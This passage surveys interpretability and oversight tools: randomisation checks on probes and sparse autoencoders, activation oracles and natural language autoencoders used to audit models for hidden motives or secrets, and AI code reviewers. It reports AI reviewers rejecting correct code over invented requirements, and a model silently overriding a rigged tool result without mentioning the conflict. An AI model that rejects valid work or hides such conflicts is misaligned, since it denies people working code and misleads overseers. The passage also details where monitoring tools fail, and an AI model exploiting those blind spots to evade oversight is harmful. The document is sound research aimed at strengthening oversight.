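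The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error covers ordinary statistical problems, such as a missing correction or results that vary with the random seed. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A mismatch between estimand and claim occurs when researchers measure one thing and assert another. For example, they might claim that a network computes sentiment because a probe can predict sentiment from its activations. The salmon-like BERT result combines estimation error with this mismatch.

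As a remedy, the paper proposes applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the finding does not pass the usual 5% threshold. If none does, p is about 0.01. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least 20 random networks. The test does not require retraining the model. The paper claims that no dead salmons can remain if the weights are fully random. That is slightly too strong, because a 5% threshold still lets through up to one random network in 20, and more if researchers test a dozen layers and report the best.

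The paper's appendix tries the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each.

| What the probe predicts | Model and data | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT, 1,000 sentences | Every layer is better, by a large margin | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT, 500 sentences | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
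| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M, place names | About 100 standard deviations better before the first layer | About 25 standard deviations better in the final layers |

Some findings therefore hold up under this test. For places, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did somewhat better. The trained layers do add geographical structure, but comparing them with guessing would also attribute to them what was already in the embeddings.

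BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to establish that advantage. The outer layers of BERT also contain information about parts of speech, much of which is in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

### Readable features in random transformers

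Sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of mostly zero numbers, can also turn a random network into something readable. They approximate an activation as a weighted sum of directions:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and each z shows how strongly that direction is present. In the standard version, training minimises

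squared error of the approximation + λ × sum of the z values

where no z is negative and a higher λ favours sparser lists. Researchers hope that each direction will match a concept the network uses. But nothing in the formula depends on what the network does with the activation afterwards.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They used TopK autoencoders with 32 active features per token. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature from texts that activated it. They scored each explanation by having a model use it to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

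In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that "dog" had no consistent representation. The control's scores fell close to chance, so the overlap did not occur because any input would have scored well.

The features in the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'poison'" can therefore accurately describe a feature in a random network, but an overseer can conclude from it only that the word is in the text, not that the model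 is planning a poisoning.

The scores of trained and random models differed more when the models were small. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that the scores differed clearly between the two, and sparse autoencoders trained on chess-playing models extracted far more from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders have found something real in a trained model, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

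In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had fixed random directions, another had a fixed random rule for when features activate, and a third could adjust its directions only within a limit. On models such as Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for explanation quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The third version still had room for real learning, because each direction could move about 37 degrees from its starting point.

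Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two set-ups, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them frequently active. The rare directions may be the important ones for an overseer, because a direction that indicates sabotage should seldom be active.

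### What a random network preserves

The main objection to these tests is based on the fact that random networks can still represent their input. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network that represents its input well may yield the same map. The two maps would then match because of the task, even if the method were sound.

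Yona and Greenfeld tried to separate the two explanations by designing tasks where the correct map should differ from the random network's map. They paired images from two groups, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the image from the first group. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted both images with the random network, but only the espresso with the trained one. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the 2018 results give no reason to prefer plain gradients to it. They still accept that nobody should use a method whose output is independent of the model.

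The objection weakens the conclusion that a method is broken because its maps survive randomisation in one task. It does not affect the cat and spaniel result of Sixt and colleagues, who compared two explanations from the same trained network and used no random network. The findings on Guided Backpropagation are also compatible with one another. Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks that would make the early layers of trained and random networks differ, so a method that depends only on the early layers would pass their test. It would still leave out the later layers, which produce the final decision.

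Adebayo and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They note that random networks can be useful representations, and that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still carry information about the architecture. But they recommend such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Heap and colleagues similarly allow that a sparse autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs. Language is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any one passage, and random layers may preserve or even amplify that sparsity.

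An overseer usually wants to know what a model learned in training, so if an explanation fits a random network equally well, that is a reason to disregard it, even if it is correct. The explanation should be judged by how much better it fits the trained network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for its probes. Randomising the whole network tests for any effect of training, while randomising all but the trained embeddings tests what the later layers add to them.

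### Several explanations for one network

A method can pass all of these tests and still give a wrong answer about a trained model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks on simple images of letters and boxes, with labels that forced each network to follow a known rule. They then tested ten methods, including gradients and Grad-CAM. When the rule involved one object, most of the methods did reasonably well on average. When it involved several, as in "answer 1 only if both boxes are present", none reached even a lenient standard of overlap with the correct regions.

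A trained network may not have a single correct explanation of the kind the tool looks for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X. Researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of parts that reproduces this behaviour when the researchers fix all the other parts at 0.

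| Proposed circuit | Output in normal use | Output with X = 0 and A forced to 1 | Output with X = 0 and B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The real network | X | 1 | 1 |

In normal use, three of the four circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out "A and B", the most complete description, and leaves the other two tied. Comparing the network with random ones doesn't break the tie, because both circuits fit equally well and would get the same p-value. If a tool reported only A as the source of a harmful behaviour, an overseer could switch A off and find that nothing changed.

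Forcing A and B to particular values identifies the correct circuit, since only the circuit with both parts matches the real network in every column. The paper argues that without that experiment, the tool should report all three circuits instead of picking one. In this example, the researchers knew which parts to force. But a large language model may have redundant pathways that operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would tell them apart is still an open problem.

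## Do tools that put a model's internal state into words know when to stay silent?

A sparse autoencoder gives the overseer a list of labels to interpret, while two newer kinds of tool write sentences. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as "Is the model hiding something?". A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. Neither has a dependable way to report that an activation contains nothing worth an overseer's time. An overseer can still sometimes get a null result by checking the tool's output for one particular claim.

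### How an activation oracle receives an activation

An oracle is a language model that developers train further on activations paired with answers. The model under inspection, called the target, reads a prompt, and software records its activations at one layer for the last few tokens. The oracle gets its own prompt, which has a placeholder token for each recorded activation and ends with a question. As the oracle processes this prompt, the software alters its activations at the placeholders. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula:

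new activation = r + s × |r| × (h / |h|)

Here r is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, h is the target's activation, the bars stand for length, and s is a strength setting that is normally 1. Dividing h by its length leaves only its direction. Suppose r has length 10 and s is 1. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, its direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the software adds (6, 8) to r. If h is (0.003, 0.004), the software also adds (6, 8).

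*Activation Oracles* (2025), which gave these tools their name, says the software adds the activation to r instead of replacing r because replacement made the activations grow excessively during training. There is a good engineering reason for discarding the length of h, since scaling to the length of r keeps the input in the range the oracle normally receives.

The training data may also teach oracles to guess. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, concluded that many answers in the standard recipe's question-and-answer set are hard to retrieve from the activations. An oracle that has to produce such an answer in training can only guess. They replaced the set with questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, which activations from the earlier part could plausibly answer. This change improved their recipe more than any other, raising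 the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that Anthropic has used to audit its Claude models before release. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation without access to the original. Training minimises

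loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

where h is the target's activation and ĥ is the reconstruction.

Both models start as copies of the target and cannot yet do their jobs. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to rebuild the activations from the lists. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce the loss further, with a penalty for straying too far from the initial writing style.

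This procedure does not allow an empty answer. The verbalizer's prompt always asks for four or five snippets, and the lists it first learned from had four or five entries because every text has some features that help to predict the next word. The output is in effect a top-k list in prose. An empty text would also get a lower reward than almost any informative one, because the reconstructor could do no better than guess an average activation. The difference would be small only if the activation was already close to the average.

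The length of the activation is missing here too. The software rescales h to length 1, multiplies it by a fixed factor and puts it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. For open models, a workable factor is about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer. Since it is the same for every activation, the verbalizer cannot distinguish a long activation from a short one. In the released version, the reconstruction also has length 1, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out. The loss then depends only on the angle between the two:

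|h − ĥ|² = 2 − 2 × cos(angle)

It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

### When the missing length matters

Discarding an activation's length removes less information than it may seem to. If an activation is a sum of directions, rescaling multiplies all of them by the same factor, so a faint trace of deception in an activation mostly about soup stays just as faint relative to the rest. Length also may not measure importance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, occasionally produces activations far longer than most others, and they rescale activations to keep training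 stable.

The loss is more serious when an overseer compares two models. *Activation Oracles* lists differences between activations as a possible input to its oracles. An auditor can subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and ask the oracle what the fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains an oracle for this purpose with the standard recipe. If the fine-tuning changed almost nothing, the difference is tiny and may be little more than noise, but the formula still adds it at the same strength as a large one. If the two models are identical, the difference is a vector of zeros, and the formula divides by zero.

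This is the same fault as dividing every score in a transcript by the largest. The auditor could avoid it by printing the length of the difference next to the answer, ideally with the lengths that harmless fine-tuning usually produces.

### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy. They used target models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They combined 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and 3 questions for the oracle to make 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The oracle never received the target's text, and the text did not contain the word, so a correct answer had to come from the activations or from luck.

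They compared five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Depending on the oracle and the method, 17% to 65% of answers were correct. The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

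| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers, default setting | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
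| Scores for a list of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. It gave 100% confidence for two answers about a model that was hiding the word "blue", although only one was correct. Agreement among samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

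Agreement among sampled answers worked well without a list of possible answers. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary. On most oracles, the probability of the written word separated right from wrong answers about as well as agreement did and needed only one answer instead of twenty, but it took more labelled data to be well calibrated.

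Scoring the listed words worked best, and at least 90% of the answers in its most confident half were right. But this method always names a word from the list. It takes the oracle's probability for each of the 20 words and rescales them to sum to 100%, which hides the total probability the oracle gave the list. If the oracle gives "moon" a probability of 20% and each of the other 19 words 1%, "moon" gets 20/39 of the total, or 51%. If all 20 probabilities were a thousand times smaller, "moon" would still get 51%, although the oracle would have put over 99.9% of its probability on answers outside the list.

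Every target model in the study had a secret, so the study cannot show how any of these methods behaves when there is none. An 80% confidence that is well calibrated among models with secrets may be poorly calibrated in an audit where most models have none.

Some oracles did produce empty answers. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle wrote nothing in 14% of cases, all of them misses. Most of the other wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the oracle's question. When Torrielli and colleagues scored the list for the samples with wrong written answers, they recovered the secret word in 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the oracle. The oracle had often extracted some information about the word without writing it down.

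Bauer and colleagues use agreement among an oracle's sampled answers to decide when it should abstain. On a similar secret-word task, 46.6% of the answers were correct. Keeping only the items where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, discarding about 60% of the 466 correct answers. An auditor would be wrong to treat the 806 abstentions as evidence that those models had no secrets.

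Oracles can also have the opposite fault. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what is asked. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. An overseer who read only the answers would have received an uninformative null result.

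### How much do autoencoders invent?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders' descriptions contain made-up details. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the target model had processed. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

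Lek and colleagues measured this in four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. An AI judge split each description into claims and checked whether the source text supported them.

| Target model | Claims without support | Share of the text they occupy | Accuracy on questions about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
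| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

The last column comes from a second test. A judge that had only the description answered multiple-choice questions about the source, such as its topic, sentiment or language, and got about four out of five right. From the same descriptions, it also picked the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of accurate information alongside the invented details. For example, one source gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the text is about to give someone's real name, but supplies "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

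Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders with the standard method, and unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. This is a worse result than Anthropic's, where the rate stayed flat, but the two analyses used different models and judges.

This can happen because of the training method. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A library's shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. If the verbalizer always wrote "Tracy" for a certain pattern, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild that pattern from "Tracy", whether or not anyone of that name was in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme version in early experiments, in which some autoencoders without the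 initial training on Claude's summaries began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that varied those initial summaries. Autoencoders that started from implausible text rebuilt activations almost as well as ones that started normally, but their descriptions remained much less plausible. An overseer therefore cannot use a good reconstruction score as evidence that the descriptions are true.

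Oracles also invent things, and a question can make this harder to spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. They think a question gives an oracle something to build a plausible story around, whereas a verbalizer has no such cue. For example, an auditor who asks "Why is the model being deceptive?" has already told the oracle that the model is deceptive.

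### Why auditors still use them

The figure of 76% to 93% does not measure how many claims about the model's thinking are false. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation, because the source text cannot settle them. A claim the text does not support may also still be true of the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its autoencoder described the user as Russian before the prompt had given any plausible hint. The description looked invented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the answers in the original language.

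The researchers confirmed other findings independently. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool call. An attribution graph, which does not depend on the autoencoder, also showed the model using an earlier answer. In another test, the descriptions showed the model planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time.

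Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but not that they show the description is correct. If an edit about rewards changes the model's answer, the underlying state could be a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The objection matters most when an overseer wants to attribute a motive to the model. The researchers could explain the Russian replies without attributing a motive, because they could inspect the training data.

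When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the descriptions for themes and seeking other evidence before trusting a finding.

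A claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring activations can still be false. Those activations come from nearly the same text, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake. Checking for recurrence helps filter out random errors but may miss systematic ones.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives further evidence that the descriptions can add something to the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with access to such a model might not need the descriptions for these questions.

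Audits are a favourable setting for a tool that always produces something, because the auditor usually starts with odd behaviour and wants ideas about its cause, and a wrong idea wastes only the time needed to check it. Anthropic also reports a test in which an AI auditor investigated a model that had been given a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder, and in under 3% when it did not. This is a real gain, but the test included no model without a hidden motivation, so it does not show how often the auditor would report one that did not exist.

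### Training that reduces invention

Lek and colleagues argue that the usual loss fails to reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The text "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the remaining two, right and left, cancel out when averaged. A reconstructor that must output one direction has an expected loss of 2 with or without the text, so the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

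Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the text, and rewards the verbalizer if the text helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, the text "horizontal" makes it much clearer that the original pointed right. The reward adds up this benefit over many noise levels. In this example the total is about one bit, the information needed to cut four possibilities to two.

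| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the source, standard training | Accuracy on questions about the source, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims and were clearer, while keeping most of the useful information. On a separate test of how well the descriptions predict whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification, they did slightly worse for two of the three models and better for the third, Gemma. Most of the claims still lack support. Flow-NLA also still discards the activation's length and cannot leave a description blank.

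Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy, in which an AI judge rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Adding this reward briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary autoencoder invented links to Berkeley and Loyola. The autoencoder trained with the reward throughout described an academic event, "likely university setting", which is less likely to be wrong but would fit a great many texts.

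The judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, because it cannot check them. The method therefore directly improves only the claims that an overseer could have checked against the text. It is unknown whether claims about hidden motives also improve.

### Tests with nothing to find

No published study appears to report what either tool writes for a vector of zeros, a random direction or the average activation, though these tests would be simple. Both tools would receive a random direction at full strength, and a confident description of it would show how much the tool can write from a meaningless input. The average activation would test whether the tool has a recognisable way of describing a state with nothing distinctive in it. These inputs are unlike those in training, so a bad result would not prove that the tool fails on real activations, but it would help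 an overseer recognise the tool's default output.

Torrielli and colleagues argue that an oracle given no activations could be right at most one time in 20, because its input would be the same for all 20 secret words. They did not test such an oracle. The limit is enough to show that the oracles' accuracy is above chance, but we still don't know what an oracle without activations would write or how often its samples would agree.

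Other researchers use real activations in which a particular concept should be absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which mainly concerns concepts that oracles fail to read, includes off-topic prompts such as "What is 15 times 27?" as a control. If an oracle often names the target's hidden concept in response to these, it is probably guessing. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counts how often descriptions of a model with one secret word mention another model's word. This was rare for most words, but for one model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was wrong. Without this count, an auditor would have taken "book" as a strong sign that it was the secret word.

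A check for a specific claim can come back negative even though the verbalizer always writes something. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge look for signs that Qwen3-8B knew it was making up a fact after a tool had failed. On transcripts without fabrication, the false-alarm rate was about 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in a similar way for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader found such a sign in any of them. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations, compared with 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test.

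These real conversations provide a rough baseline, and the contrast with the coding test is hard to explain by the tool constantly making things up. Small differences are less convincing, because with 2 flags in 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

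The false-alarm rate also depends on how many tokens the overseer samples. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at every token, a 4% rate from 50 tokens would mean about 0.08% per token. Sampling 1,000 tokens per transcript would then flag about 56% of harmless transcripts. Anyone who samples more tokens to avoid missing something has to measure the rate again.

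## Do AI reviewers and auditors pass work that has no fault?

AI reviewers and auditors give a verdict themselves, unlike activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state and leave the verdict to the overseer. They accept or reject a program, list a paper's weaknesses, or judge whether a model has a hidden fault. Some current reviewers accept correct work almost every time, at least for short programs, but others reject a lot of it. Some tests can't show whether a reviewer accepts correct work because everything in them has a fault.

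### Why a test needs correct work

A reviewer that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only faulty work. On a test of 100 buggy programs, it beats a second reviewer that rejects 90 of them. If the test also includes 100 correct programs and the second reviewer rejects only 5 of those, the second reviewer gets 185 of 200 answers right, while the first gets 100.

The correct programs should also resemble the buggy ones. If the buggy programs were longer, a reviewer could do well by rejecting long programs. Researchers avoid this by pairing a correct and a faulty solution to the same task and showing the reviewer one at a time. Rejecting the correct solution is a false alarm, and accepting the faulty one is a miss.

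### How GPT-4o came to reject most correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, built such pairs for over 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks. They gave five models a task description and one solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. Jin and Chen used three prompts. In the shortest, they asked only for a yes or no. In another, they also asked for an explanation after the answer. In the longest, they asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

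The more the prompt asked for, the more correct programs GPT-4o rejected. On HumanEval, a benchmark with 164 tasks, it did as follows:

| What the prompt asked for | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 43 (26.2%) | 4 (2.4%) |
| Verdict, then explanation | 96 (58.5%) | 0 |
| Verdict, then explanation and fix | 120 (73.2%) | 0 |

The longest prompt prevented 4 misses and caused 77 extra false rejections. A developer might accept that if a missed bug would be very harmful, but each rejection also became less informative. A rejection multiplied the odds that a program was buggy by about 3.7 with the shortest prompt, but by only 1.4 with the longest. An acceptance became more informative, since all 44 programs that GPT-4o accepted with the longest prompt were correct.

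The other models were less consistent. On the same benchmark, the longest prompt raised false rejections from 26.2% to 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 57.3% to 84.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation lowered its false rejections from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised its misses from 6.7% to 14.6%. OpenAI found a similar trade-off in 2024, when it trained a critic model that found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did but also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

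Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed in general terms that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% cited a requirement that was not in the task, 13.2% described a nonexistent boundary error, such as a loop stopping one step early, and 11.7% misread the task. The models mostly claimed that working code did not work, and rarely complained about its style or speed.

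Jin and Chen also tried to filter out false rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. In a separate run on HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's false rejections from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its misses rose from 0 to 1.8%. The improvement is weak evidence of the reviewer's own ability, because a developer who had the benchmark's tests could run them on the original program.

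These percentages come from an earlier generation of AI reviewers. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, came out in September 2025.

### Newer reviewers on hardware code

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models, most of them newer. The benchmark has 114 matched pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. The bug is a real mistake by an AI code generator in 97 pairs, and engineers inserted the bug by hand in the other 17. Mahmud checked every label by simulation. For each review, the model received a specification and one module, and could answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain".

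Across all 12 models there were 325 false rejections and 59 misses, out of 1,368 opportunities for each. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounted for 30 of the misses. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Correct modules rejected, of 114 | Buggy modules accepted, of 114 | Factor by which a rejection multiplies the odds of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 4 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 19 |
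| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | 0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 30 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 2 | 1.7 |

The best models almost solve the task. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of the modules correctly and rejected under 2% of the bug-free ones, while GPT-4.1 rejected 59%. A test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 higher, because GPT-4.1 missed 2 bugs and Haiku missed 4.

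The difference matters more when bugs are rare. If 5% of modules were buggy, about 74% of Haiku's rejections would be right, compared with about 8% of GPT-4.1's. Haiku's figure is imprecise because it depends on only two false rejections, but the gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

A larger model was not always a better reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 13 correct modules, many more than the smaller Haiku 5.5. The models invented reasons for rejection that resembled those in Jin and Chen's study. They misapplied Verilog rules, added timing or reset requirements that the specification did not contain, and rejected legal constructs from a newer version of the language.

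Some apparent errors by the reviewers were errors in the benchmark. Mahmud found that in six of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs had produced half of the apparent misses, so Mahmud removed them from the main results. Only one of the remaining modules was misjudged by all 12 reviewers, and its specification did not match the benchmark's own solution. Anyone who measures false alarms on supposedly clean work has to check that the work has no faults.

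### Reasons before the verdict

Mahmud's results help explain why asking for explanations made GPT-4o worse. The standard prompt in *RTLReviewBench* asked for the verdict first and then a short reason. An alternative prompt reversed the order and told the model to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step, which improved the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points. Mahmud also tested each change separately to find out which one mattered. Each cell below gives the share of correct modules rejected, followed by the share of buggy modules accepted.

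| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 58.8%, 1.8% | 53.5%, 2.6% | 38.6%, 3.5% |
| Verdict first, then step-by-step tracing | 61.4%, 3.5% | 58.8%, 3.5% | 34.2%, 1.8% |
| Short reason first | 33.3%, 10.5% | 23.7%, 13.2% | 27.2%, 2.6% |
| Step-by-step tracing first | 19.3%, 8.8% | 18.4%, 14.0% | 15.8%, 3.5% |

Tracing after the verdict tripled the length of the answers but did not improve accuracy on average. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so reasoning that comes after the verdict cannot change it. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong function. When the reason came before the verdict, the models got all 15 right.

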